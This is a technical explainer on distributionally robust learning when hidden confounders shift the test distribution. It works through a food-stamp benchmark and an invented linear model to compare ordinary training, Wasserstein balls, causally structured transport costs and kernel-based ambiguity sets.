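# Distributionally robust learning when hidden confounders shift the test distribution

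## What changes when a hidden confounder shifts, and what does distributionally robust learning promise?

Distributionally robust learning is a family of methods for training predictive models to work on data unlike their training data. These methods consider a set of possible data distributions and choose the model whose worst error across that set is lowest, whereas ordinary training chooses the model with the lowest average error on the training data. The approach developed in statistics, operations research and control theory. Machine learning researchers are interested in it because models regularly lose accuracy when they are used in a new hospital, a new state or a new year.

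The settings where a model is trained and used often differ in variables that nobody recorded. Such a variable is a hidden confounder if it influences both the model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. If its distribution changes between training and use, the relation between inputs and outcome usually changes too. A model fitted to the old relation will then be wrong, and more data from the training setting won't fix it.

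An outreach worker might want to predict from survey answers which poor households already receive food stamps (SNAP), the federal food-assistance programme that US states administer. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) made this one of 15 public test problems in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*. They took data on low-income adults with a child in the household from a national census survey, held back the East South Central region (Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee), and trained models on the rest of the country. The best tuned tree-based model was 2.39 percentage points less accurate in the held-back region.

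The survey records households. It does not record the rules they live under, and those rules differ a lot. The US Department of Agriculture lets states widen eligibility through a policy called broad-based categorical eligibility, and USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026) charts the results. Alabama's gross income limit under the policy is 130% of the federal poverty guidelines and Kentucky's is 200%. Mississippi and Tennessee do not appear in the chart at all. So a family at 150% of the guidelines, with no elderly or disabled member, is under the income limit in Kentucky and over it in Alabama, and the two families can look identical in the survey. (The chart dates from June 2026 and the survey data are older, so it illustrates the problem and can't account for the 2.39 points.)

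Gardner and colleagues call these policy differences a confounder. The rules clearly influence who receives food stamps; it is less clear that they also influence the inputs, though a family near an income limit has a reason to limit its earnings. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) give a clearer, hypothetical example in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, where several manufacturers build drones. Unmeasured manufacturing quality affects both recorded features, such as battery mass, and how those features translate into flight speed. A new manufacturer would have a different distribution of quality.

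### How one unrecorded change moves several distributions

X denotes the recorded inputs, Y the outcome and U the hidden confounder. An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a state, a hospital or a drone maker. A covariate shift changes the distribution of X but not the distribution of Y given X. A concept shift changes the distribution of Y given X. The literature uses these terms more loosely. Gardner and colleagues, for instance, call any change in P(X) a covariate shift, whatever else changes. They also think nearly all real shifts mix several kinds in unknown proportions.

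Since the model has X and lacks U, the most it can learn is P(Y | X). Prashant, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, write that quantity as an average over the confounder:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, U = u) · P(U = u | X), summed over the values u.

The left-hand factor in each term is the chance of the outcome for a given kind of household under a given policy. The right-hand factor is how common that policy is among households of that kind. Bayes' rule then brings in the overall distribution of U:

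P(U = u | X) = P(X | U = u) · P(U = u) / P(X).

If P(U) changes and everything else stays fixed, the weights in the average change and so does the average, even though no household under any given policy behaves differently. Suppose, for example, that 60% of families at 150% of the poverty guidelines receive food stamps under a generous rule and 10% do under a strict one. If four in five such families in the training data live under the generous rule, the model learns a rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. In a region where only one in five do, the correct rate is 20%.

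P(X) and P(Y) are also averages of P(X | U) and P(Y | U) over P(U), so both generally change when P(U) does. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) points out that when U causes both X and Y, a change in P(U) can produce covariate shift, label shift (a change in P(Y)) and concept shift simultaneously. Many existing methods assume that one distribution, such as P(Y | X) or P(X | Y), stays fixed. P(Y | X) does stay fixed if U directly affects only X and X causes Y, as does P(X | Y) if U directly affects only Y and Y causes X. When U directly affects both X and Y, both conditional distributions can change.

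However, P(Y | X) stays the same when P(U) changes if U gives no further information about Y once X is known, or if X reveals U completely. Otherwise, the part that stays the same is P(X, Y | U), the joint distribution of inputs and outcome at each value of the confounder. Nobody can directly fit this distribution or check that it is invariant, because U is unobserved.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in P(Y | X) are prevalent in tabular data about human affairs because such data leave out variables and contain hidden confounders. Shifts in image data mostly concern X, since people label a photograph of a cat as a cat wherever it was taken. The 2.39-point food-stamp gap is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the gap combines the effects of any changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y | X).

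### Three events that look alike in the data

When a model fails in a new place, we observe only that the joint distribution of X and Y is different there. Several quite different causes could explain this, and the remedy depends on which one occurred.

In the strict sense, a confounder shift changes the distribution of U but not U's effects on X and Y. Rahiminasab and colleagues assume this kind of shift, which they call latent shift. The distribution of U differs between environments, but the distributions of the inputs and outcome given U do not. A new drone maker with shoddier workmanship is an example, provided that shoddy workmanship affects a drone in the same way whoever makes it.

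Alternatively, something else may change X while the distribution of U stays the same. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2025) studies a linear version. There X is the sum of an environment-specific shift and a noise term, Y is a fixed linear function of X plus its own noise, and a hidden confounder may make the two noise terms correlated. Only the shift term varies between environments, but P(Y | X) can change along with P(X) because X becomes more or less informative about U. Suppose a boom in one industry spreads out household incomes for reasons unrelated to food-stamp policy. Income then becomes a weaker indicator of which policy a family lives under, and a model that implicitly used it as one predicts less accurately. The linear model excludes interventions on the confounder itself, so a guarantee derived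 from it does not extend to confounder shift.

The remaining possibility is that U's effect on X or Y changes. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a photographer who mostly takes pictures of dogs and stamps a watermark on them, so a classifier learns to treat the watermark as evidence of a dog. The photographer is the confounder. The classifier generalised poorly when the photographer's pictures were missing from the test data, a change in how common the confounder is. It also generalised poorly when the photographer began taking cats and dogs equally, a change in the confounder's effect on the outcome. The paper predicts the same trouble if the photographer redesigns the watermark, a change in the confounder's effect on the input. In these last two cases P(X, Y | U) itself changes, so the assumption behind any method that relies on it staying fixed no longer holds.

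Whether a change shifts the confounder or its effect depends partly on how U is defined. On 10 November 2026, the Department of Agriculture proposed narrowing a policy that lets states widen food-stamp eligibility (AP, 2026). If U is the income limit where a family lives, the rule would shift the confounder, because more families would face low limits while the effect of each limit stayed the same. If U is whether the state has adopted the policy, the rule would change what adoption does, so the confounder's effect would shift. Anyone who assumes stable effects is therefore also assuming that U is defined finely enough for the effects to be stable.

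### The robust objective and its guarantee

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It pools the training data and picks the model g with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how far the prediction g(X) lies from Y. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the single training distribution with an ambiguity set, the set of distributions Q that the method guards against, and solves

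minimise over g: the largest value, over all Q in the set, of E_Q[loss(Y, g(X))].

Here E_Q means the average when the data follow Q. The distinctive part of DRO is the inner problem of finding the worst Q. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call this nature's subproblem, because the modeller picks a decision and an adversarial nature picks the distribution. If the set contains only the training distribution, DRO reduces to ordinary training.

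The result depends on the choice of ambiguity set. Kuhn and colleagues trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when one knows only the mean and variance of demand. Scarf's ambiguity set held every distribution with those two values. Such sets always include some wildly implausible distributions, since very different distributions can share a mean and variance. Researchers later turned to balls, which contain every distribution within a chosen distance of the training distribution. A popular measure is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability mass needed to turn one distribution into another. A third option, group DRO, takes the worst case over predefined groups in the training data, such as states.

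The chosen model's ceiling is its largest expected loss over the distributions in the set. If the test distribution lies in the set, the model's expected loss on it is guaranteed to be at most the ceiling. This is true by definition and needs no causal assumptions. If the test distribution lies outside the set, the guarantee gives no bound on the loss.

People use this guarantee for two purposes that are easily confused. The first is to account for sampling error. A finite sample only approximates the distribution it came from, and a ball around the sample can cover the difference. For that purpose the radius should shrink as data accumulate, and Kuhn and colleagues note that when it reaches zero, the problem becomes ordinary optimisation under the true training distribution. The second purpose is to protect against a new environment. Surveying more households in Ohio does not reduce the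 difference between Alabama and Kentucky, so the radius has to stay large however much data there are, and the training data do not determine how large it should be.

Another difficulty, which Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, is that a distance ball limits how big a shift may be without modelling how it arises. A narrow ball may leave out the shifts that matter, while one wide enough to include them may also include distributions that the real mechanism could never produce, and the method then sacrifices performance to protect against those too. Kostin and colleagues make a related criticism of robust methods in general: one of the main reasons they fail is that the worst case used to judge the model was not known during training.

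### A worked example

A small linear model shows how much hangs on the choice of set. No one measured any of the following figures; the model is invented, and every number comes from the algebra shown. Let U, V and e be independent standard normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X = U + V

Y = X + 2U + e.

U is the hidden confounder, V is everything else that affects X, and e is noise in the outcome. Equations like these, which state how each variable arises from its causes and noise, form a structural causal model. Raising X by one unit while holding U fixed raises Y by one unit, so the causal slope is 1.

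The model predicts Y by bX, and the loss is the squared error. Substituting the two equations gives

Y − bX = (U + V) + 2U + e − b(U + V) = (3 − b)U + (1 − b)V + e.

To get the risk, meaning the average squared error, square this and take the mean. The cross terms drop out as long as U, V and e stay independent and V and e have mean zero:

risk = (3 − b)² E[U²] + (1 − b)² E[V²] + 1.

In training, both E[U²] and E[V²] equal 1. Setting the derivative of the risk to zero gives (3 − b) + (1 − b) = 0, so with plenty of data ERM converges to b = 2, with a risk of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The causal slope, b = 1, has a higher training risk of 4 + 0 + 1 = 5. ERM's extra unit of slope improves prediction in the training environment because X carries information about U. Given X, the best guess of U is X/2, so the average of Y given X is X + 2(X/2) = 2X.

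Now send the model to three tests.

**Test A** reweights the data by X so that E[X²] rises from 2 to 4, with everything given X unchanged. Yang and colleagues prove in general that weights depending only on X leave P(Y | X) intact, so this is a covariate shift. Reweighting makes U and V correlated, and the risk formula above no longer applies, but another route is easy. The error splits into the scatter of Y around 2X, which is still 3, and the gap between bX and 2X, which gives

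risk on A = 3 + 4(b − 2)².

ERM scores 3, exactly as in training, even though the overall variance of U has risen from 1 to 4/4 + 1/2 = 1.5. The score is unchanged because U's relation to X is the same as in training.

**Test B** is a confounder shift that moves the mean of U from 0 to 3 and leaves its variance at 1, so E[U²] = 9 + 1 = 10. The risk becomes 10(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1, which is 10 + 1 + 1 = 12 for ERM. The best guess of U given X is now X/2 + 1.5, so the average of Y given X is 2X + 3. ERM still has the right slope, but its predictions are too low by 3 everywhere, which adds 3² = 9 to the original risk of 3. Including an intercept in training would not have helped, because its fitted value would have been zero.

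**Test C** raises the variance of V from 1 to 10 and leaves U unchanged. The risk is (3 − b)² + 10(1 − b)² + 1, and ERM scores 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 again, but for a different reason. X now consists mostly of V, so the best guess of U given X drops from X/2 to X/11. The average of Y given X is then 13X/11, or about 1.18X, so ERM's slope of 2 is too steep.

Compare the causal slope and, as a foil, b = 3:

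| Slope | Training | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1 (causal slope) | 5 | 7 | 41 | 5 |
| b = 2 (ERM) | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| b = 3 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 41 |

With b = 1 the V term cancels and the error is 2U + e. No disturbance to V can affect its error, so the model scores 5 on test C, but its full exposure to U gives it 4 × 10 + 1 = 41 on test B. With b = 3 the U term cancels, the error is −2V + e, and the two scores swap. Calling a model "robust" is therefore meaningless without naming the shift. From correct calculations, someone who ran only test C would report that causal models are robust and ERM is fragile, while someone who ran only test B would report that the causal model is the worst of the three.

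A change in the confounder's effect on Y also changes the ranking of the slopes. Suppose U and V are distributed as in training. If the coefficient 2 in Y = X + 2U + e becomes 4, the error is (5 − b)U + (1 − b)V + e, and the mean squared error is 17 for the causal slope (b = 1), 11 for ERM (b = 2) and 9 for b = 3. If the coefficient becomes −2 instead, the error is −(1 + b)U + (1 − b)V + e, and the mean squared errors are 5, 11 and 21, in the same order.

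In this example, DRO's guarantee holds for whatever ambiguity set one chooses. Suppose the set contains the training distribution and test B. Test B's risk is the higher of the two at every slope except b = 3, where they are equal, so DRO minimises 10(3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1. This gives b = 31/11, about 2.82, with a worst-case risk over the set of about 4.6. On test C, which is outside the set, the same model's risk is about 34. If test C replaces test B in the set, DRO gives b = 13/11, with the same worst-case risk of about 4.6 and a risk of about 34 on test B.

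The cautious response is to guard against both tests. Test B's risk minus test C's is 9(3 − b)² − 9(1 − b)² = 36(2 − b), so B has the higher risk below b = 2 and C has the higher risk above it. Between 1.18 and 2.82, B's risk falls and C's rises as b increases, so the worst-case risk is lowest where the two are equal. DRO with both tests in its set therefore returns b = 2, the same slope as ordinary training, with a worst-case risk of 12.

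## Does a Wasserstein ball protect against a shift in a hidden confounder?

A Wasserstein ball does not generally protect against a shift in a hidden confounder. It protects against limited changes in the recorded data, which in linear regression means shrinking the coefficients towards zero. A shift in a hidden confounder may require smaller or larger coefficients, and the training data don't show which. The method therefore improves predictions under some hidden shifts and worsens them under others.

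The ambiguity sets for the robust fits at the end of the worked example contained the test distribution by construction, an advantage nobody has in practice. Someone who cannot list the possible test distributions usually uses a ball around the training distribution instead and hopes it contains the test distribution.

### What the ball contains

The training distribution can be pictured as mass spread over points (X, Y). A transport plan specifies how much mass moves from each point to each other point, and a transport cost assigns a number to each move. If that number is the squared length of the move, the Wasserstein distance of order 2 between two distributions is the square root of the smallest average transport cost over all plans that turn one distribution into the other. The ball of radius r contains every distribution within distance r of the training distribution.

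Raising every household's X by 0.5 produces a distribution at Wasserstein distance 0.5 from the original. Moving 1% of households by 5 units gives the same distance, since 0.01 × 25 = 0.25 and the square root of that is 0.5, provided no other transport plan between the two distributions has a smaller average squared distance. A ball of radius 0.5 therefore allows either a small change for everyone or a large change for a few.

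Squared loss needs a Wasserstein distance of order 2 or higher to keep the worst-case loss finite. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, note that the worst-case loss is infinite if the loss grows faster than the p-th power of the distance moved, where p is the order. With order 1, moving a fraction ε of the mass by a distance D uses εD of the radius but can add about b²εD² to the average squared error. If D grows while εD stays equal to the radius, the error goes to infinity.

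The modeller also decides which variables may move. Most work on regression puts an infinite penalty on changing Y, so that only X moves. Wang, Si and Liu (2026), in *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this the convention and say that it typically gives cleaner formulas. Moving X while Y stays fixed changes the relation between them, so the intuition offered by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, that one trusts the way Y arises once X is known, is misleading here. The overall distribution of Y stays the same, which excludes many possible shifts.

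### Why the worst case equals a penalty

The search covers infinitely many distributions, but Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) solved it exactly for linear regression with squared loss in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*. With a single input, their proof takes three steps. In these steps, R = Y − bX is the error at a data point, MSE is the average of R² over the training data, and Δ is the distance that X moves.

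**Replace the budget with a price.** Instead of limiting the total movement, charge γ for each unit of squared movement. Any distribution in the ball has average squared movement of at most r², so its risk is at most

γr² + the average over data points of: the largest value, over Δ, of [(R − bΔ)² − γΔ²].

This holds for every γ ≥ 0. By the duality theorem, the lowest of these bounds is exact, so solving for each data point separately doesn't loosen it.

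**Solve for one data point.** The expression in square brackets expands to R² − 2bRΔ − (γ − b²)Δ². If γ is below b², moving X further always pays and the value is infinite. If γ is above b², the best move is Δ = −bR/(γ − b²), and the value is γR²/(γ − b²). Averaging over the data gives

worst-case risk = the smallest value, over γ > b², of γr² + γ·MSE/(γ − b²).

**Choose the price.** Let s = γ − b². The expression becomes MSE + r²b² + sr² + b²·MSE/s. The last two terms are smallest at s = |b|√MSE / r, where they add up to 2r|b|√MSE. The total is a perfect square:

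worst-case risk if only X moves = (√MSE + r|b|)².

If Y may move too, with ordinary straight-line distance, a move of length ℓ can change the error by ℓ√(1 + b²), where before it could change it by only ℓ|b|. The same three steps then give

worst-case risk if X and Y move = (√MSE + r√(1 + b²))².

Blanchet and colleagues prove both results for any number of inputs, with a norm of the coefficients replacing |b|. One choice of norm gives the square-root lasso, which statisticians already used for regressions with many inputs. For logistic regression, the same approach gives the ordinary loss plus a norm penalty. Outside such models, the equivalence is usually approximate. Gao and colleagues show that for a broad class of smooth losses and a small radius, the worst case is close to the average loss plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes with the data.

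The second step also shows which distribution the method protects against. At each point, X moves in proportion to the model's existing error, in the direction that increases it. If b is positive and the model predicts too little for a household, the household's X falls and the prediction falls further. There is no particular reason for changes in food-stamp rules or drone workmanship to follow this pattern.

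### The worked example at radius 0.5

In the invented model, X = U + V and Y = X + 2U + e, and the training risk of slope b simplifies to 2(b − 2)² + 3. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, state the X-only formula for the true distribution as well as for a sample, so it applies even with unlimited data. At radius 0.5, Wasserstein DRO minimises

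√(2(b − 2)² + 3) + 0.5|b|.

For positive b, setting the derivative to zero gives 2(2 − b) = 0.5√(2(b − 2)² + 3). Squaring both sides gives (2 − b)² = 3/14, so b is about 1.54, compared with 2 for ERM.

On test B, where the confounder's mean rises from 0 to 3, the risk worsens from 12 to about 22.7. On test C, where the variance of V rises from 1 to 10, the risk improves from 12 to about 6.0.

Both results occur because the penalty r|b| always pulls the slope towards zero. Starting from 2, the slope moves towards 1, the causal slope, which is immune to changes in V, and away from 3, the slope that is immune to changes in U. Wasserstein DRO does better on test C only because it makes the slope smaller, so the better score is not evidence that it recovered some of the causal relation.

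The result reverses if the confounder's effect on Y is −1 instead of 2, so that Y = X − U + e. The error is then −bU + (1 − b)V + e, the training risk is 2(b − 0.5)² + 1.5, and ERM gives b = 0.5. The causal slope is still 1, but the slope at which changes in U don't affect the error is now 0, so shrinkage moves b towards it. At radius 0.5 the robust slope is about 0.17, which lowers the risk under the same shift in U from 3.75 to about 2.0 but raises the risk under the same shift in V from 3.75 to about 7.9.

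No analysis of the training data can tell the two cases apart from X and Y alone. Suppose there is no confounder, X has variance 2, and Y = 2X plus independent noise of variance 3. X and Y then have the same joint distribution as in the original example, which is normal with mean zero, variances 2 and 11, and covariance 4. The Wasserstein ball is therefore the same too, and DRO returns 1.54 in both cases. Without the confounder, however, the best slope remains 2 no matter how the distribution of X changes. A kernel-based ball has the same limitation because it is also built from the joint distribution of X and Y.

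### Would a larger radius help?

If only X may move, raising the radius above 0.5 to try to contain test B makes matters worse. By the algebra above, the slope b falls as r grows, following (2 − b)² = 3r²/(4 − 2r²), until it reaches zero at r² = 16/11. It stays at zero for every larger radius.

| Radius, only X moves | Slope | Guaranteed ceiling | Training risk | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
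| 0 (ERM) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 1.54 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 22.7 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 10.4 | 6 | 50.5 | 6.5 |
| 1.21 or more | 0 | 11 | 11 | 92 | 20 |

The ceiling never rises above 11, yet the risk on test B reaches 92. This does not contradict the theorem, because test B lies outside the X-only ball at every radius. Every distribution in that ball has the training distribution of Y, but since Y = 3U + V + e, moving the mean of U by 3 moves the mean of Y by 9. Test C also lies outside the ball at every radius, because the variance of Y rises from 11 to 20. So does test A, where the variance rises to 19, even though it is a pure covariate shift. The method therefore did not guarantee the improvement on test C at radius 0.5.

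The ball can contain test B if Y is allowed to move. Test B shifts every point by 3 in X and 9 in Y, and no transport plan moves the points less, so the distance is √(3² + 9²) = √90, or about 9.49. A ball of that radius contains test B, so the guarantee applies. Minimising √(2(b − 2)² + 3) + 9.49√(1 + b²) gives a slope of about 0.13 and a ceiling on the risk of about 162. The actual risk on test B is about 84.

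The guarantee holds, since the robust model's score of 84 is below the bound of 162, but it is useless. ERM has no guarantee for this shift, yet it scores 12. A model that ignores X scores 92, so the robust model loses nearly all the predictive benefit of X.

DRO's guarantee is correct, but the method does badly on test B because the worst case it guards against is nothing like test B. In a ball of radius 9.49, ERM's worst case is (√3 + 9.49√5)², about 526, so by DRO's standard a slope of 0.13 is far better than a slope of 2. Sliding every point by (3, 9) changes the error by 9 − 3b, which is only 3 at ERM's slope. A move of the same length in the most harmful direction, with Y rising and X falling, changes it by about 21. DRO gives up the useful part of the slope to protect against moves that a shift in U cannot produce, because U pushes X and Y in the same direction.

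On test C the larger ball does better. The squared distance between two normal distributions with mean zero and covariance matrices S and T is tr S + tr T − 2√(tr(ST) + 2√(det S · det T)), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and det is its determinant. For training and test C this is 13 + 31 − 2√(346 + 2√306), or about 4.96, so a ball of radius 2.23 contains test C. This radius gives a slope of about 0.55, a ceiling of about 27 and a risk on test C of about 9.0. That risk is lower than ERM's 12, but the much smaller X-only ball had an even lower risk, although it didn't contain test C.

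Liu and colleagues prove a general bound that suggests the same conclusion. For losses with bounded slope, a model's excess risk on any distribution in the ball is at most its excess worst-case risk plus four times the radius times the loss's steepest slope. The extra term grows with the radius, so the bound is loose when the ball is wide enough to cover a large shift.

### Who chooses the radius?

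The best-developed theory of the radius deals with sampling error. One approach makes the ball large enough to contain the true training distribution with high probability. Blanchet and colleagues point out that this radius shrinks only at the rate n^(−1/d), where n is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data.

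They propose a less demanding criterion: the smallest radius for which, with 95% confidence say, the true coefficients are the best fit to at least one distribution in the ball. This radius shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as much data. For the worked example with only X movable, their large-sample formula gives

r² = (3.84/n) × (3 × 2)/(3 + 2² × 2) ≈ 2.1/n,

where 3.84 is the 95% point of a squared standard normal variable, 3 is the scatter of Y around 2X, 2 is the variance of X, and 2² is the square of ERM's slope. A sample of 100 households gives a radius of about 0.14, and 10,000 give about 0.014. The "true coefficient" in this calculation is 2, the slope that ERM would find with unlimited data from the training environment. It isn't the causal slope, and it isn't the best slope on test B.

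That calculation does not involve a new environment. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare two ways of setting a threshold that a future test score should fall below with high probability. When the test distribution may differ from the calibration distribution, they require a known bound on how much the two differ as an input. They note that even without a shift, the radius that certifies DRO's guarantee depends on properties of the unknown distribution.

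In the example, tuning the radius on held-out training data instead would select a value near zero, because with plenty of data ERM is already the best model for the training environment. Tuning on test C would select a radius of about 0.79, which brings b to 13/11, the best slope for that test. Tuning on test B would select zero, because every positive radius worsens performance there.

### Where Wasserstein DRO does help

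The robust method helps most clearly when there are few samples and many inputs, because ERM then fits noise and shrinking the coefficients reduces the resulting error. Blanchet and colleagues simulated data with 300 inputs, of which three affected the outcome, and noise of variance 100, so no model could be expected to have a test error much below 100. With 350 training samples, the average test error was 702.7 for ordinary least squares and 122.6 for the robust method with its radius set by their formula. With 10,000 samples, the errors were nearly equal, at 107.7 and 106.0.

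Another experiment used real diabetes data with 64 predictors and only 142 training cases, and the test error was 1.38 for least squares and 0.60 for the robust method. These experiments are about a decade old, and their test data came from the same source as the training data, so they provide evidence about overfitting but not about performance at a new hospital. The square-root lasso with its penalty chosen by cross-validation did slightly better than the robust method on the diabetes data (0.57) and in the 350-sample simulation (117.3). The DRO theory added a way to set the penalty without repeated fitting.

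In the more recent *Representation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang and colleagues also say that the penalty can improve estimates, especially when data are scarce and X has many dimensions. They criticize the standard method for treating all features alike, whether or not they carry information.

Perturbed inputs are the other favourable case, and the guarantee fits the problem. Suppose that in the worked example the recorded X picks up extra measurement noise of variance 0.9 at test time, while Y is unchanged. Given Y, the variance of X is 2 − 4²/11, or about 0.545, in training and 1.445 in the test. The optimal transport plan stretches X around its conditional mean, which gives a distance of √1.445 − √0.545, or about 0.46, inside the X-only ball of radius 0.5. The noise adds 0.9b² to the risk, raising it to 6.6 for ERM and about 5.6 for the robust slope of 1.54, so the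 ceiling of 6.9 holds.

A stricter version limits how far each point may move, whereas the versions above limit the average distance. Liu and colleagues explain that this recovers adversarial training, which prepares a model for small, deliberate changes to its inputs. An attacker or a faulty sensor changes the input after the outcome is settled, as the X-only ball assumes, but a shift in a confounder changes the outcomes too.

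### Building causal structure into the transport cost

The ball did badly on test B because it allowed movement in every direction, while a change in U moves points in just one. Each extra unit of U adds 1 to X and 3 to Y, so it changes the error by 3 − b. Suppose the transport cost allowed only such moves and measured their length in units of U. The derivation above would then give a worst-case risk of (√MSE + r|3 − b|)², and the penalty would pull the slope towards 3 instead of towards zero. With r = 3, enough to contain test B, the best slope is exactly 3. The ceiling is 5 and so is the risk on test B, against 12 for ERM. (On test C this slope still scores 41.)

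A ball can therefore protect against a confounder shift if its geometry matches the confounder's effects. This requires knowing the ratio of 3 to 1, which the joint distribution of X and Y does not determine. Several methods build outside knowledge into the transport cost, but none of those below supplies the ratio.

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport*, order the causal versions of optimal transport by how much causal structure they preserve. Adapted transport preserves only the causal order, so a variable's new value may depend on the old values of that variable and earlier ones, but not later ones. Graph-based transport, which they credit to Cheridito and Eckstein, preserves the graph of which variables directly affect which. Their own version preserves the structural equations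 and lets only the noise terms change. They argue that preserving the graph alone is too permissive, because a graph contains an arrow even where one variable barely affects another, and a graph-based ball therefore ignores how weak the effect is.

Working with the noise terms has practical advantages. If these terms are independent, each can have its own transport cost, and the radius needed to cover sampling error shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the number of dimensions. The method can use estimates of the equations that converge to the truth, so the equations need not be known. A relaxed version replaces the strict causal constraint with a penalty, which makes the computation easier.

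*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (2025), by the same three researchers, uses causal equations for a different purpose: individual fairness, meaning that similar people should receive similar predictions. In one of its examples, each unit of education raises income by two units. A change of 0.05 in education then changes income by 0.10, and a plain distance on the recorded features adds the two to get 0.15. The paper instead measures the distance between people using their underlying noise terms, which avoids counting one cause several times. It also assigns zero distance to changing a sensitive attribute such as gender, once the equations have been used to calculate what else would change with it.

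Wang, Wang and colleagues use a non-causal method in their 2025 paper. They take the coefficients of models trained on other data and discourage or forbid movements of X that change those models' predictions. The resulting penalty shrinks the new coefficients towards multiples of the old ones instead of towards zero. That could help on test B if an earlier model carried the right information. With a single input, however, the strict version forbids all movement and reduces to ERM.

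| Transport cost | Must the causal equations be known? | Are hidden confounders allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | They may exist, but the ball takes no account of them |
| Adapted | No, only the causal order | The order constraint does not exclude them, but nothing models them |
| Graph-based | No, only the graph | No, the noise terms must be independent |
| Structural causal, strict or relaxed | Yes, known or estimated | No |
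| Causally fair | Yes, known or estimated | No |
| Guided by earlier models | No, only earlier coefficients | They may exist, but nothing models them |

Both 2025 papers by Ehyaei and colleagues explicitly assume that there are no hidden confounders, because a hidden variable that affects two others makes their noise terms dependent. That assumption is false in the worked example, but an analyst who believes that X causes Y without confounding would estimate the equation Y = 2X + noise. A structural ball keeps the 2X fixed and varies the distributions of X and the noise independently. The error of slope b is (2 − b)X + noise, so b = 2 gives the lowest worst-case error, and the method returns the ERM solution.

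The structural ball does much better than the ordinary ball on test B. In terms of X and Y alone, test B looks as if the mean of X and the mean of the noise had each risen by 3, a distance of √18, or about 4.24. The structural ball of that radius contains the test. Its ceiling is (√3 + 4.24)², about 36, compared with 162 for the ordinary ball, and its risk is 12, compared with 84. Using the wrong causal model avoided the harmful shrinkage but gave no improvement over ordinary training.

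Supplying the correct causal slope would not fix the method. With Y = X + noise, the noise is 2U + e, which has covariance 2 with X, so the independence assumption already fails in the training data. An analyst who imposed that assumption anyway would get b = 1 and a risk of 41 on test B. The ball has to account for the direction in which the confounder moves X and Y together, and anchor regression is designed to estimate such directions by comparing environments.

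## Does a kernel-based ball protect any better?

Using a kernel distance to define the ball does not solve the problem. Researchers have built balls from kernels, functions that score how similar two data points are. These balls have one advantage, which is that as a sample grows, its distribution approaches the source distribution much faster in a kernel distance than in Wasserstein distance. But the standard kernels guard against changes in every direction, as the ordinary transport cost does. In the worked example, a kernel ball wide enough to contain the shift in U gives a model that does far worse than one from ordinary training.

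### Distance between average features

We can compute features such as X², √2·XY and Y² from each household's record z = (X, Y). Averaging each feature over a distribution gives a vector called the distribution's mean embedding. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two distributions is the straight-line distance between their mean embeddings.

A kernel k(z, z′) multiplies the matching features of two points and adds up the products. For the three features above, this gives

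X²X′² + 2XX′YY′ + Y²Y′² = (XX′ + YY′)² = (z·z′)²,

so a computer can find the answer without listing the features. The shortcut is essential for the popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−|z − z′|²/2σ²), which has infinitely many features. It equals 1 when two points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. To get the squared MMD, take the average similarity of two random points from the first distribution, add the same average for the second, and subtract twice the average similarity between a point from one and a point from the other.

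The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD detects. Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of the kernel xx′, whose only feature is x itself. Two normal distributions with mean 0 then have an MMD of zero, even if one has variance 1 and the other has variance 100. A ball of any radius around one contains the other, so DRO has to guard against both. With the Gaussian kernel, the MMD between any two different distributions on a bounded domain is positive.

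Staib and Jegelka (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods*, point out that for a bounded kernel, the MMD between a sample and its source shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, whereas a Wasserstein ball that has to contain the source shrinks far more slowly in high dimensions. With the Gaussian kernel and 95% confidence, a formula in Zeng and Lam (2021), *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, gives an MMD radius of about 3.45/√n, which is 0.34 for 100 households and 0.034 for 10,000. Even this radius is cautious, and *Distributionally Robust Safe Motion Planning with Contextual Information* (2025), which calls a bound of the same form conservative, estimates a smaller radius by resampling the data.

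### How kernel DRO finds the worst case

The ambiguity set in kernel DRO contains every distribution within MMD ε of the training data. Searching over these distributions directly is hard, but Zhu and colleagues prove that one can search for a function instead.

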